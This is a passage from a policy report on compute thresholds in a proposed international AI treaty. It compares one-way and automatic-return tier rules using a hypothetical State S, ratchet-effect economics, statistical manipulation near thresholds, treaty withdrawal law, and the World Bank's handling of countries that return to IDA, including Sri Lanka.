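State S is therefore 53 times more capable than it was and 950 times further behind the frontier. A treaty with an *absolute* threshold, which compares a state's capability with a fixed level, would keep it in the heavy tier. A treaty with a *relative* threshold, which compares it with the frontier, would have released it long ago. The 100,000-chip line is absolute in hardware but does not account for methods. It releases State S in the fourth year, although crossing the line marks no change in what the state can do.

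Some researchers have suggested correcting for methods by measuring "effective compute", which adjusts FLOP for efficiency somewhat as economists adjust money for inflation. A threshold might then read "10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that there is no agreed way to calculate this, and agreement seems unlikely soon, since estimates range from 1 to 60. The idea is also awkward to apply to states. If efficiency improves three times a year, the line at 100,000 chips would have to fall to 1,235 after four years to mark the same capability. State S would be further above the line than when its supply stopped, and dozens of states that never built a frontier model might cross it too, each of which would need inspectors.

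The right threshold depends on the danger the treaty is meant to address. An absolute threshold fits many kinds of misuse better. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen is no less dangerous because another country has a better one, since people do not become harder to infect when AI improves. Cyberattacks are a mixed case. Defenders with newer models can find and repair weaknesses before a state with older models exploits them, so an attacker's position relative to the frontier matters, but only where defenders have made the repairs.

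A race for the lead is about relative position almost by definition. If governments fear that a rival will reach decisive military or economic superiority first, they aren't worried about a state 950 times behind in hardware. Holding that state to the heaviest limits on training would burden it and do little to reassure the leaders.

A treaty would also change both rates. Scher and colleagues want to cap training runs and restrict research that makes training more efficient. If the cap held, the frontier would stop growing, and State S's computing power would have fallen by only a third relative to it. If the research limits also held, much of the 53-fold gain would never happen. An absolute and a relative threshold would then give similar answers, and the number of chips would be a fairer guide. Under a weaker treaty that only asks for reports and audits, the two thresholds diverge as described.

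### Whether know-how survives

The 53-fold figure depends on State S's engineers keeping up, and the literature on nuclear weapons gives some reason to doubt that they would. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that a country, or even the whole world, could partly lose the ability to build nuclear weapons. Their argument rests on the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. As Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes them, explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols and so stored and copied. Tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, has not been written down and perhaps cannot be, so people pass it on in person or learn it by trial and error.

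Much of their evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the article, writes that the physicists essentially had the idea of the bomb by the spring of 1943. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years after the first plans for the laboratory, it had a technical staff of around 3,000. They had to solve problems that physics textbooks didn't cover. They had to design a special gun, work out how to shape plutonium, cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, and make detonators fire almost simultaneously.

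Countries that copied the bomb had similar trouble. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Soviet scientists still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, partly because they had to make plutonium in a country ruined by war. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though several of its scientists had worked on the original. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from such cases that if the designers retired or died without training successors, a later generation would have to do something closer to reinventing the bomb than copying it.

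MacKenzie and Spinardi thought people willing to take short cuts could still assemble a crude device reasonably quickly, as South Africa to some extent did. There is also evidence that design is the easy part. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They managed a design, but nobody asked them to build it, and MacKenzie and Spinardi locate most of the tacit knowledge in the building.

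Training AI models involves tacit skill as well. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to train larger transformers with one standard method on batches of more than 128 examples, yet other researchers had come close to the usual results with the same method after finding the right settings. Finding such settings takes practice, some of it on large machines. In 2020 a team at OpenAI published a formula for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. The formula was wrong, partly because the team had fitted it to small models, and a team at Google DeepMind corrected it two years later. The two formulas diverge noticeably only at large scale, so a state limited to small runs would have had little chance of noticing the error on its own.

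Engineers can also emigrate faster than they retire, as Russia's IT specialists did in 2022. If a few hundred of State S's engineers know how to run a cluster of 100,000 chips, and half of them take jobs abroad in the first year, State S could lose that skill long before it loses the chips.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways, most of which help State S. Nuclear laboratories kept their work secret, whereas AI researchers publish papers, code and data. State S could read the correction to the 2020 formula instead of having to discover the error itself. Data may also matter more than methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared model designs and training texts from 2019 with later ones and found that the better texts accounted for most of the improvement, though they call this a naive reading of their result. Anyone can download the open collections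 they used, and files are easier to move across a border than an engineer's skill. Leading companies keep many of their best methods and data to themselves, however, and State S would learn of those late or never.

The model itself can do some of the work of the people who left. Scher and colleagues note that some large technology companies were already claiming in 2025 that AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed bomb designers who insisted that their computer programs did not remove the need for human judgement. A language model differs from those programs because its weights contain skills that nobody can put into words. Anyone can copy those skills as a file, so they are not lost when the people who have them die. How far an old model could replace experienced engineers in running a large cluster is an open question, but State S would have it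 available every day.

State S has also had little time to lose its tacit knowledge, which in the nuclear case takes a generation. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with winding up its materials and institutions and changing how people think about the weapons. State S has done none of this. It has only failed to replace broken chips for four years, and its engineers still get practice because it operates almost 100,000 working chips.

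### Old weights and free ones

The case for keeping duties on State S because it still holds its old weights has a serious weakness, which is that anyone can download open-weight models that are not far behind the best closed ones. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That estimate compares countries, but it is also a fair guide to the gap between open and closed models, because DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies publish their weights.

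The frontier rose by 0.55 points a year on Ho and colleagues' capability score, and the gap between GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and GPT-5, released in 2025, was 1.05 points. Suppose State S's model was at the frontier when its supply stopped and that open models trail the frontier by six months. Anyone could then download an equally capable model half a year later. After four years the best free model would be about 1.9 points better, almost twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A duty to guard State S's weights would by then protect a model worse than one that every other government, company and criminal group could download for free.

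This argument is strong for general-purpose models, but it depends on the frontier continuing to advance and on developers continuing to publish their models. A treaty could stop both, and the stricter it was, the more the old weights would matter. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, nobody could legally train a successor to a model trained with 10^26, and State S's old weights might stay among the most capable in the world for as long as the cap lasted. If the treaty also restricted open publication, the free substitutes would stop improving.

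Defenders of lasting duties can also argue that State S's original weights may contain capabilities that its developers withheld from the public version, such as skill in finding security flaws. A free general model that is better on average could still be worse at finding those flaws, although one several years ahead would probably be just as good.

The ability to remove safeguards is a weaker reply. Whoever holds a model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests, which customers of an online service cannot do. But people who download open weights can do the same. State S has an advantage here only over open models whose developers kept dangerous material out of the training data, because retraining those models brings out less.

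Private data is the best reply to the claim that open models will catch up with the models State S keeps. S may have trained a model on military records, unpublished laboratory results or intercepted communications, and general improvements alone will not let open models match it. Such a model need not be large. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers redirected to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical warfare agents. The Biden executive order on AI set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold for general models.

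At full speed, 1,000 chips reach 10^23 FLOP in 28 hours, so a state that had never come near the heavy tier could train its own dangerous biological model if it had the data. This risk justifies a duty to guard particular models, wherever they are, but it gives little reason to keep all of State S's heavy duties in place just because the state once had 150,000 chips.

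## How a permanent tier changes what states do

A permanent tier affects governments long before their computing power shrinks. If crossing the threshold means heavy duties for good, a government planning a data centre that would take its country over it may build a smaller one, build it in another country or keep it secret. Economists first studied this kind of behaviour in Soviet factories.

### The ratchet effect

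Soviet planners gave each factory an output target and raised it for the following years if the factory met or beat it. As Bhaskar explains in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, this gave managers less reason to make an effort in the present. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) described the use of current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. In his model, an enterprise weighs today's reward against tomorrow's harder target.

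In an invented example, a manager earns 100 roubles for each unit above the target and loses 100 for each unit below it, and next year's target equals this year's output. One extra unit earns 100 roubles now and costs 100 next year, when output returns to normal. At a discount rate of 5%, the manager is about 5 roubles better off. If the planners never lowered a target, the extra unit would cost 100 roubles in every later year, a loss worth 2,000 roubles today.

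Weitzman assumed that planners fix their method of revising targets in advance and stick to it. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, thought this unrealistic. Their planner does not know whether a factory is productive and can rewrite the pay scheme after seeing the first year's output. A productive factory may then hold its output down to the level of an unproductive one, because a planner who knows what it can do will leave it no surplus in the second year. Factories hide their productivity more when they care a lot about the future and lose little by hiding it. In most cases the planner does best to pay a higher bonus in the first year than it would in a one-year scheme.

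For a state near a compute threshold, building a large cluster is like beating the target, and the heavier tier is like the higher target. Freixas and colleagues' point about promises also applies. An automatic return rule would make a state more willing to graduate only if the state believed it could come back down. If downgrades needed approval from a council on which the United States and China each hold a veto, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, a state that either disliked would not count on getting one. A rule written into the treaty text would be more believable.

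### What graduation costs

Let c be the yearly cost of the heavy tier's duties over and above those of the lighter tier, r the yearly discount rate, and p the yearly chance that the state's compute falls back below the line. The state pays at the end of each year. Under a one-way rule it pays every year for ever, so the cost in today's money is

c/(1 + r) + c/(1 + r)² + … = c/r

Under automatic return it pays in year t only if it has not yet fallen back, which has probability (1 − p)^(t − 1). The sum is then

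c/(r + p)

With r = 5% and p = 10%, graduation costs 20c under the one-way rule and 6.7c under automatic return. A 10% yearly chance of falling back means a state stays in the heavy tier for ten years on average. (This p is unrelated to d, the share of chips that fail each year, although both are 10% in the examples.) The cost of a conditional downgrade falls in between, and is 10c if a quarter of the duties remain as residual duties after the state falls back.

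Whether the state crosses depends on b, the yearly benefit of the extra compute after paying for the hardware. The benefit ends when the compute is gone, so it is worth b/(r + p) under either rule. Under automatic return the state crosses if b is greater than c. Under the one-way rule it crosses only if b is greater than c × (1 + p/r), which is 3c here. The choice of rule therefore changes the decision only for states with b between c and 3c, which cross under automatic return but stay below the line under the one-way rule.

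Before State S graduated, it had 99,000 H100-equivalents and was considering buying 51,000 more, which would have cost about $1.6 billion at 2025 prices. If the heavy duties cost $100 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, graduating would add $2 billion in costs under a one-way rule, more than the price of the chips. Under automatic return, it would add about $670 million.

| Yearly chance of falling back (p) | Cost of graduating, one-way rule | Cost of graduating, automatic return | Yearly benefit needed to cross, one-way rule |
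|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20c | 20c | 1c |
| 2% | 20c | 14.3c | 1.4c |
| 10% | 20c | 6.7c | 3c |
| 30% | 20c | 2.9c | 7c |

A state that is sure of its chip supply has little reason to care which rule the treaty contains. The United States is probably close to the first row of the table, since American companies design most of the chips and Washington decides who may buy them. States that import their chips are further down, and how far down depends partly on Washington's decisions. A one-way rule therefore deters states that depend on foreign suppliers much more than it deters the leaders.

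The model leaves out several things that would change the numbers:

- It holds c constant, although some duties shrink along with the chips, so the true cost of a one-way rule is probably below 20c.
- It assumes that a state that falls back stays down. If it might climb again, automatic return costs more than 6.7c, though still less than 20c.
- It treats p as bad luck. Under automatic return, a state can also choose to fall back.
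- It gives governments long horizons. A minister who expects to leave office in a few years may act as if r were 25%, and then the two costs are 4c and 2.9c, which is hardly worth a fight.
- It has no exit, so the state cannot leave the treaty.

The second and fourth points weaken the case against a one-way rule. The fourth fits Freixas and colleagues' model, in which a factory that cares little about next year has little reason to hide how much it can produce.

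### Staying below the line

The best measurements of what people do near a legal size limit come from France, where many labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. They combined the distribution of firm sizes around the limit with a model in which abler managers run larger firms, and estimated that the laws cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They put the cost to the economy at 3.4% of GDP in their main case, where wages adjust only partly, and at 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

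A burden of about 2% was therefore enough to keep many firms smaller than they would otherwise have been. But the study measures only the effect of having a limit. It doesn't compare a limit that binds permanently with one that firms can recross, so it doesn't show how much permanence adds. Governments may also respond differently from small firms. The owner of a firm with 49 workers has little reason to fear a competitor that has hired 60, while a government that fears a rival's AI might accept almost any burden to cross the limit. The French pattern is a better guide to middle-sized states that want AI for their economies than to the two or three racing for the lead.

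A state that stopped at 99,000 chips would give up very little. If several states stayed just below the line, they would have nearly the same hardware as states in the heavy tier but much lighter oversight.

States can also stay below the threshold by building abroad. If the treaty counts chips by territory, companies from a state with 99,000 chips can put their next cluster in a neighbouring country, much as Chinese firms already rent chips in Southeast Asia. A small country that hosts foreign data centres could then enter the heavy tier because of chips its own companies do not use, and under a one-way rule it would keep the duties after the foreign customers had left. The American rule on remote access, in force since November 2026, shows how quickly customers might have to leave. Careful host countries would limit foreign data centres to stay out of the heavy tier, or ask the customers'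 governments to share the tier's costs.

The simplest response is to refuse to join, and this isn't limited to states near the threshold. Suppose a state with few chips thinks it has a 5% chance each year of reaching the threshold. With the numbers above, the present value of the duties it might one day carry is 10c under a one-way rule and 3.3c under automatic return. A permanent tier would also add to the suspicion, which Stauffacher expects anyway, that the leading states want to stop others from catching up. However, states outside Scher and colleagues' treaty lose access to AI chips, which a state hoping to reach the threshold needs more than most.

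### Under-reporting

A government can also cross the line without reporting it. The closest evidence comes from the International Development Association (IDA), the part of the World Bank that gives grants and cheap loans to poor countries. Since 1987 a country has qualified partly by having an income per person below a set line, which was $580 at first and $1,175 by 2010. *The Effect of Aid on Growth* (Galiani, Knack and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 countries that rose above the line between 1987 and 2010. It estimated that aid from all donors fell by about 59% as a share of national income, because other donors tended to cut back as well. So a government near the line has a strong reason to make its country look slightly poorer than it is.

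Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017), in *Does it pay to be poor?*, tested whether governments act on this. If some lower their income estimates to stay under the line, unusually many countries should fall just below it. They compared early income figures from old printed editions of the *World Bank Atlas* with the heavily revised figures on the Bank's website. The early figures showed a pattern that fits manipulation, but only among countries that depended on aid. The pattern held up in a variety of statistical models, though it was somewhat sensitive to leaving out single countries, and it did not appear in the revised figures. In an earlier version, *Are Development Statistics Manipulable?* (2014), they described their findings as "more suggestive than definitive".

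Knack, Xu and Zou (2014), in *Interactions among donors' aid allocations*, also looked for countries bunching just below the line and found no evidence of it. The two results may well be compatible. Galiani and colleagues, a team that includes all three of these economists, took income figures from the Bank's downloadable database, and Kerner and colleagues found no evidence of bunching in those figures either. Together, the studies suggest that a few aid-dependent governments may have understated early estimates and that later revisions removed most or all of the bias. That would be a modest amount of cheating given how much aid was at stake.

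Underreporting could be either more or less common under an AI treaty than under rules based on national income. National income is an estimate with wide margins, so a statistics office can lower it by choosing one defensible assumption over another, whereas inspectors can count chips. But a treaty with inspectors mostly in the heavy tier would check states just below the line less closely than those above it, and the uncertainty in Epoch AI's count of chips smuggled into China is about 13 times State S's threshold. A state that got its chips by smuggling would also have to expose its suppliers to report them honestly.

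Revisions years later would correct the record, as they seem to have done for incomes. Under a one-way rule, this gives a state that has already hidden its chips a reason to keep hiding them, since discovery brings permanent duties no matter how many of the chips have failed by then. Under automatic return, the state could wait until its actual stock fell below the line and report honestly from then on.

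### When fewer states above the line is the aim

Soviet planners wanted more output, so the ratchet effect simply hurt them. Negotiators of a safety treaty, however, may be glad if states stop at 99,000 chips, because each additional state that can train frontier models adds a competitor to the race and a place from which someone could steal weights. Scher and colleagues want to prevent some kinds of training altogether, so a rule that discourages large stocks of chips would help them. On this view, the 20c deters states from crossing the threshold, and the one-way rule is right to set it high.

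This is a serious argument, but a one-way rule is a poor way to act on it. The rule adds the most burden for states that are likely to lose their compute and hardly any for states with secure supplies, which are the most likely to lead a race. Negotiators could impose the same 20c burden on State S by tripling the duties and allowing automatic return. State S would then carry the heavier duties only while it had the chips.

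A one-way rule also stops deterring a state once it has entered the heavy tier. State S carries the heavy duties whether it has 150,000 chips or 15,000, so after a collapse it can rebuild without taking on more duties, and it gains nothing by agreeing to stay small. Under automatic return, it would have to reconsider the burden of the heavy tier each time it approached the threshold. A negotiator who wants to keep newcomers out of that tier might therefore prefer the one-way rule, while one who wants former leaders to stay small has a reason to prefer automatic return.

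The choice also depends on what the duties are for. If the heavier duties mainly limit what states may do, a state that stays small to avoid them still serves their purpose. But apart from the caps on training, most duties in current proposals are meant to make states' activities visible through registers and inspections, and inspectors see less of every state that stays just below the threshold.

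### Dips and sanctions under automatic return

Automatic return also creates bad incentives, because it takes effect so quickly. State S could store, sell or switch off a little over 50,000 of its chips, drop to the lighter tier, do whatever it did not want inspectors to see, and then bring the chips back. A forbidden training run of 10^26 FLOP would take less than two weeks on its remaining chips. If the treaty counted chips by owner, State S's companies could sell 51,000 chips to a foreign leasing company and rent them back the next day without moving them.

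States probably wouldn't often cut their computing power just to get lighter duties. Anyone who reads the register could see the drop, and the other parties would wonder why a state had suddenly shed a third of its chips. In none of the studies above did a government make a real cut to get under a threshold. French firms refrained from growing, and the World Bank's clients, if they did anything, adjusted numbers on paper. But a state has to do it only once to train a dangerous model, so rare cases matter more here than they do for aid. Waiting periods and similar conditions can block most such attempts.

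States near the line can also change tiers repeatedly without meaning to. If a country's imports only replace the chips that fail, its stock could settle at around 100,000. Each late shipment would move it down a tier, and the next delivery would move it back up. Inspectors would leave and return, and the state would pay each time to stop and restart the same duties.

Under automatic return, sanctions can lighten the duties of the state they are meant to restrain. Suppose a rival government, worried about State S's AI programme, stops the sale of chips to it. Four years later State S falls below the line and the inspectors leave, although its old model and better training methods may have left it more capable than when the sales stopped. Relations between the two countries are probably poor by then, so the rival needs information more than before but has less of it.

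A sanctioning government could try to keep inspections in place by setting its chip controls so that State S stayed just above the threshold, but it would then be selling chips to a country it considers dangerous. It could instead rely on satellites and spies, which work fairly well for huge sites and badly for small ones. Some governments might decide against chip controls altogether because they think inspections protect them better. That would be sensible if the inspections were good, but it would give State S an argument against every future restriction on its imports.

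A one-way rule avoids this but creates a grievance, because State S must still meet the duties that came with its computing power after foreign governments have taken that power away. If the suppliers are also the treaty's most powerful members, other import-dependent states will notice that the same governments control their chips and vote on their obligations. They would then use a higher p in the calculation above, and more of them would stay below the line or outside the treaty.

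### When a tier also brings benefits

The calculation so far counts only the costs of the heavy tier. Real treaties often attach benefits to higher status, such as a seat on a council, access to shared research or a say over the rules. If these are worth v a year, the net cost of graduation is (c − v)/r under a one-way rule and (c − v)/(r + p) under automatic return. With v at 0.7c, State S's net cost falls from 20c to 6c under the one-way rule and from 6.7c to 2c under automatic return.

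If v is larger than c, the incentives reverse. States want to graduate, and automatic return becomes a threat, because a state that lost its chips would then lose its seat too. A one-way rule would protect the seat but leave power with countries that no longer have much compute. Similarly, the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have kept their seats since 1945 despite large changes in their relative strength.

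States that want to be in the heavy tier would overstate their compute. Governments do exaggerate when they gain from it. Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, compared official statistics with independent household surveys in several African countries and found that the official numbers systematically overstated progress. One cause was an aid programme that paid governments according to the vaccination rates they reported. Another was that schools misled their own governments, and enrolment figures drifted away from the survey estimates once the state paid a grant per pupil. Data-centre operators would be in the schools' position under an AI treaty, because a ministry fills in its chip register from what companies tell it. The figures could therefore be too high or too low without the government knowing.

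The lighter tier may also bring benefits, such as subsidised access to compute for states that have little. A state that graduates would lose them, and c should include that loss. At the World Bank, a country that falls back can sometimes regain its cheap loans through reverse graduation. Under a one-way rule in an AI treaty, a state whose chips had failed would have neither its own compute nor the help meant for states without any.

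### Leaving the treaty

The 20c figure assumes that a state stays in the treaty for ever, but most states would be able to leave. Suppose the treaty allows withdrawal on four months' notice, the period that Finke recommends for a limit on frontier AI. Once its computing power had fallen, State S would face $2 billion in permanent duties if it stayed. If it left, it would pay about $33 million for the notice period and bear any losses in trade, reputation and security. A one-way rule can keep State S in the treaty only if those losses are very large.

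A permanent tier is weakest against the states it burdens most, because they may have little to lose by leaving the treaty. The main material penalty for being outside Scher and colleagues' treaty is losing access to AI chips, which means little to a state that export controls have already cut off. The remaining penalties are political, and a heavily sanctioned state may feel it has little reputation left to protect. A state that left would no longer owe even the lighter duties, including any protection of its old weights, so the other parties could end up with less than if it had returned to those duties automatically.

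*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which workers took the place of Soviet factories and employers the place of planners. Ratchet effects were substantial when there was no competition in the labour market and almost absent when there was. A state has no rival AI treaty to join, so its position is closer to that of the workers without competition, but its right to withdraw gives it some of the leverage that competition gives workers. If the heavy tier's duties are too burdensome for a state whose computing power has shrunk, the other parties have to worry that it will leave.

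Existing treaties differ in how easy they are to leave. Finke lists notice periods of three months in New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, six months in its predecessor START, twelve months in the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and two years in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Arms treaties usually require the departing state to name "extraordinary events" that have put its supreme interests at risk. The United States did so when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its departure from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty a year later, and many parties still do not recognise the withdrawal. A state that had lost a third of its chips to a foreign embargo could plausibly invoke such a clause, since it covers events related to the treaty's subject.

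The ban treaty, unusually, prevents a state at war from completing its withdrawal until the war ends. A similar clause in an AI treaty would apply to a country in Russia's position, whose data centres are being hit by drones. It would keep a state from leaving when it was most likely to want unsupervised military AI and least able to pay for inspections.

A state could even withdraw and rejoin to get into a lighter tier. The United States left the Paris climate agreement, rejoined soon afterwards and later gave notice that it would leave again. If State S left an AI treaty and rejoined as a new member with fewer than 100,000 chips, it could enter the lighter tier. To keep the rule one-way, negotiators would have to specify that a state that rejoins returns to its old tier, and State S might then not rejoin.

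A treaty that expires also limits the damage. Finke suggests a five-year agreement with a possible two-year extension. Over five years, at the earlier discount rate, a one-way rule costs State S 4.3c and automatic return costs it 3.6c. Negotiators might reasonably ignore a difference that small. The argument about permanent tiers therefore matters mostly for long treaties, or for short ones that states expect to renew without changes.

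If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives a state few ways to leave. Under Article 54, it can leave if all the other parties agree. Under Article 56, it can leave without their agreement only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. The remaining option is Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances, and State S would find each of its conditions hard to meet.

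State S's claim would probably fail simply because the change was foreseeable, since negotiators who rank states by their chips would expect the numbers to change. If they had discussed a downgrade clause and rejected it, the record of the talks would defeat the claim. State S's best argument is that the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent, because it accepted heavy duties as a country with more than 100,000 chips. But the change must also radically transform the duties still to be performed, and having fewer chips mostly makes them easier. Only fixed costs, such as a permanent inspectorate, would be a greater burden on a poorer state. Finke finds it hard to predict which changes would qualify, but suggests that one likely case is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than its members. State S's situation is nearly the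 opposite, since it is a member whose own computing power has shrunk.

Article 62 also bars a state from relying on a change caused by its own breach of an international obligation to another party. A state under sanctions for invading its neighbour would face that objection. Courts have been strict even with states that had not invaded anyone. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to end a 1977 treaty on a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary had cited political changes in eastern Europe and the project's shrinking economic value, and a state whose AI market had collapsed would make a similar argument. The court held that the stability of treaties requires such claims to succeed only in exceptional cases. A state that did succeed would have grounds to leave or suspend the treaty, but no right to move to a lighter tier.

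## How development institutions treat countries that fall back

Development institutions sort countries into groups that get more or less help and, unlike general treaty law, have ways for a country to move back down. Some countries that grew too rich for help later became poor again. Countries in the lower group get cheap loans, tariff-free exports or aid rather than lighter duties, so these schemes are only a partial model for an AI treaty. But their managers have had to decide in actual cases which countries could return, on what evidence and how fast.

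### Thirteen returns to cheap loans

To qualify for IDA, a country should have an income per person below a cut-off, which was $1,315 in the fiscal year that ended in June 2024. It should also lack creditworthiness, meaning that it could not service new debt at market interest rates over the longer term. Countries that have passed the cut-off often stay for years because they still don't qualify for ordinary loans. The Bank calls them "gap" countries if they can borrow only from IDA, and "blend" countries if they can also borrow from the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), its arm for less generous loans. A country has graduated when it can borrow only from the IBRD.

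Of the 46 countries that had graduated from the World Bank's International Development Association (IDA) by November 2023, 13 (28%) had returned, according to the *IDA20 Mid-Term Review* (2023).

| Country | Fiscal year of return | Cause | Income per person | Cut-off | Status in fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1989 | Lower oil prices | $370 | $580 | Blend |
| Egypt | 1991 | Gulf crisis, domestic policies, lower oil prices | $630 | $700 | Graduated again |
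| Honduras | 1991 | Devaluation | $483 | $700 | Gap |
| Nicaragua | 1991 | Internal and external imbalances | Probably below cut-off | $700 | Gap |
| Philippines | 1991 | Devaluation, Gulf crisis | $645 | $700 | Graduated again |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 1992 | Recession | $730 | $740 | Gap |
| Zimbabwe | 1992 | Economic mismanagement | $650 | $740 | Blend, inactive |
| Cameroon | 1994 | Recession, devaluation | $780 | $835 | Blend |
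| Republic of Congo | 1994 | Recession, lower oil prices | $805 | $835 | Blend |
| Indonesia | 1999 | Asian financial crisis | $770 | $925 | Graduated again |
| Papua New Guinea | 2003 | Trade shock, drought | $760 | $885 | Blend |
| Syria | 2017 | Civil war | $1,153 | $1,185 | IDA only, inactive |
| Sri Lanka | 2023 | Economic collapse, debt default | $3,820 | $1,255 | Gap |

Most of these countries were hit by events they did not control, such as falling oil prices. But the Bank also readmitted Zimbabwe, whose trouble it blamed on economic mismanagement, and Syria during its civil war. It considered how well governments had managed their economies and what reforms they planned, but a government's own mistakes did not rule out a return. A return did not guarantee any money, either. Zimbabwe and Syria have both fallen far behind on their debts to the Bank, which has made no new loans to Zimbabwe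 since 2000.

The Philippines and Honduras returned to IDA in the same fiscal year after devaluing their currencies. The Philippines graduated again within three years, but Honduras was still in IDA in 2024. Egypt took eight years to graduate again, and Indonesia took almost ten. Drafters of a rule for AI tiers would face similar uncertainty, because a state that has just lost a third of its chips could recover in two years or not at all.

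In the table, Côte d'Ivoire was only $10 below the cut-off and the Republic of Congo $30, so a slightly understated income could have put either country under it. A lack of creditworthiness is harder to fake. Nine of the 12 countries that returned before Sri Lanka restructured their foreign debts, and most of the nine received large reductions. Creditors do not usually accept losses to help a government appear poor, so these reductions were good evidence that the countries' financial trouble was real.

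The Bank also became slower to graduate countries. Dobronogov, Knack and Wilson (2020), in *Moving Up the Ladder*, found that it began to weigh more factors after the returns of the 1990s, including the risk of debt distress and a country's institutions. Income, creditworthiness and size predicted graduation throughout the period they studied, while life expectancy, lower poverty and stronger institutions became significant predictors only in the later years. Only three countries have returned since 1999, probably in part because of the Bank's caution, though debt relief and better commodity prices may also have helped.

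Caution about graduating countries from IDA costs the poorest countries money. *A Better Outcome for the Poorest* (Mathiasen, Landers and Martinez, 2026) counts 47 IDA countries above the income cut-off and argues that lax graduation lets them crowd out countries with no other source of finance. It calls for clearer rules with fixed milestones. An AI treaty could likewise prevent most downgrades by making states wait longer before they take on heavier duties, but inspectors would then see less of every state that had just built a large stock of chips.

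### Sri Lanka

Since 1987, IDA's loan agreements have included a clause that doubles repayments of principal for borrowers that have grown richer. In its current form, the clause applies only if a country has been above the income cut-off for three years in a row and is creditworthy, and a five-year grace period has passed. The Bank had applied the clause to 18 graduates, including Sri Lanka, which graduated in 2017.

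Sri Lanka's growth was already weakening in 2019. The pandemic then cut tourism and the money that Sri Lankans abroad sent home, two of the country's main sources of foreign currency. The government ran short of money to pay for essential imports and foreign debt, and in April 2022 it stopped paying its foreign creditors. The World Bank also blames policy mistakes and political turmoil for the crisis.

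Sri Lanka asked to return to IDA. The donors and other members that oversee IDA endorsed the request on 2 November 2022, and the Bank approved it on 5 December, less than eight months after the country's default. World Bank (2022) cites a sustained deterioration that had reduced incomes, reversed gains against poverty and damaged the country's access to financial markets. While the request was pending, the Bank redirected $325 million of existing IBRD loans and $71 million from other existing operations to basic services.

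On income alone, Sri Lanka did not qualify to return to IDA, because its $3,820 per person was about three times the cut-off. Every earlier returnee with a known income had been below the cut-off. The Bank argued that Sri Lanka's income would soon fall below its level at graduation and come close to the 75th percentile of IDA countries.

The return brought Sri Lanka new loans with conditions. In June 2023 the Bank approved a $500 million credit, according to the World Bank's *Memorandum of the President of the IDA to the Executive Directors*. It paid out half the next day and held back the rest until the government had met further conditions. The Bank also cancelled the faster repayments that graduation had required. In this report's terms, it lifted the duty instead of keeping it as a residual duty. This made sense because the clause is based on the assumption that richer countries can repay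 faster, and Sri Lanka no longer could.

Other schemes did not follow the Bank's decision. The G20, a group of large economies, has a Common Framework through which creditor governments coordinate debt relief for poor countries. The Bretton Woods Project, a watchdog critical of the Bank and the IMF, explains in *Civil society calls for debt cancellation and end to IMF mandated austerity* (2026) that Sri Lanka could not use the framework because it counted as a middle-income country when it defaulted. It adds that Sri Lanka had to negotiate with its creditors case by case. An AI treaty could cause the same problem if other agreements, such as export licences or research partnerships, referred to its tiers. A downgrade would then help State S only where those agreements used the state's current tier.

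Sri Lanka's recovery has been slow. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) approved a four-year loan programme in March 2023, and the country was still on it in May 2026, when the IMF released another $695 million (IMF 2026). By then Sri Lanka had received about 78% of the total.

### The Bank's proposed rule

After Sri Lanka's return, IDA's donors and other members asked the Bank's management for a framework to guide such decisions. In November 2023, management proposed one that would cover every country that borrows only from the IBRD, including those that had never been in IDA.

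The old cut-off had become almost useless for identifying countries that had fallen back. The Bank adjusts it for inflation but not for growth in world income, so it fell from 17.4% of world income per person in fiscal 1989 to 10.3% in fiscal 2024. Had it kept pace, it would have been $2,225 instead of $1,315. Countries now graduate at incomes so far above the cut-off that even an economic collapse might not bring them back below it.

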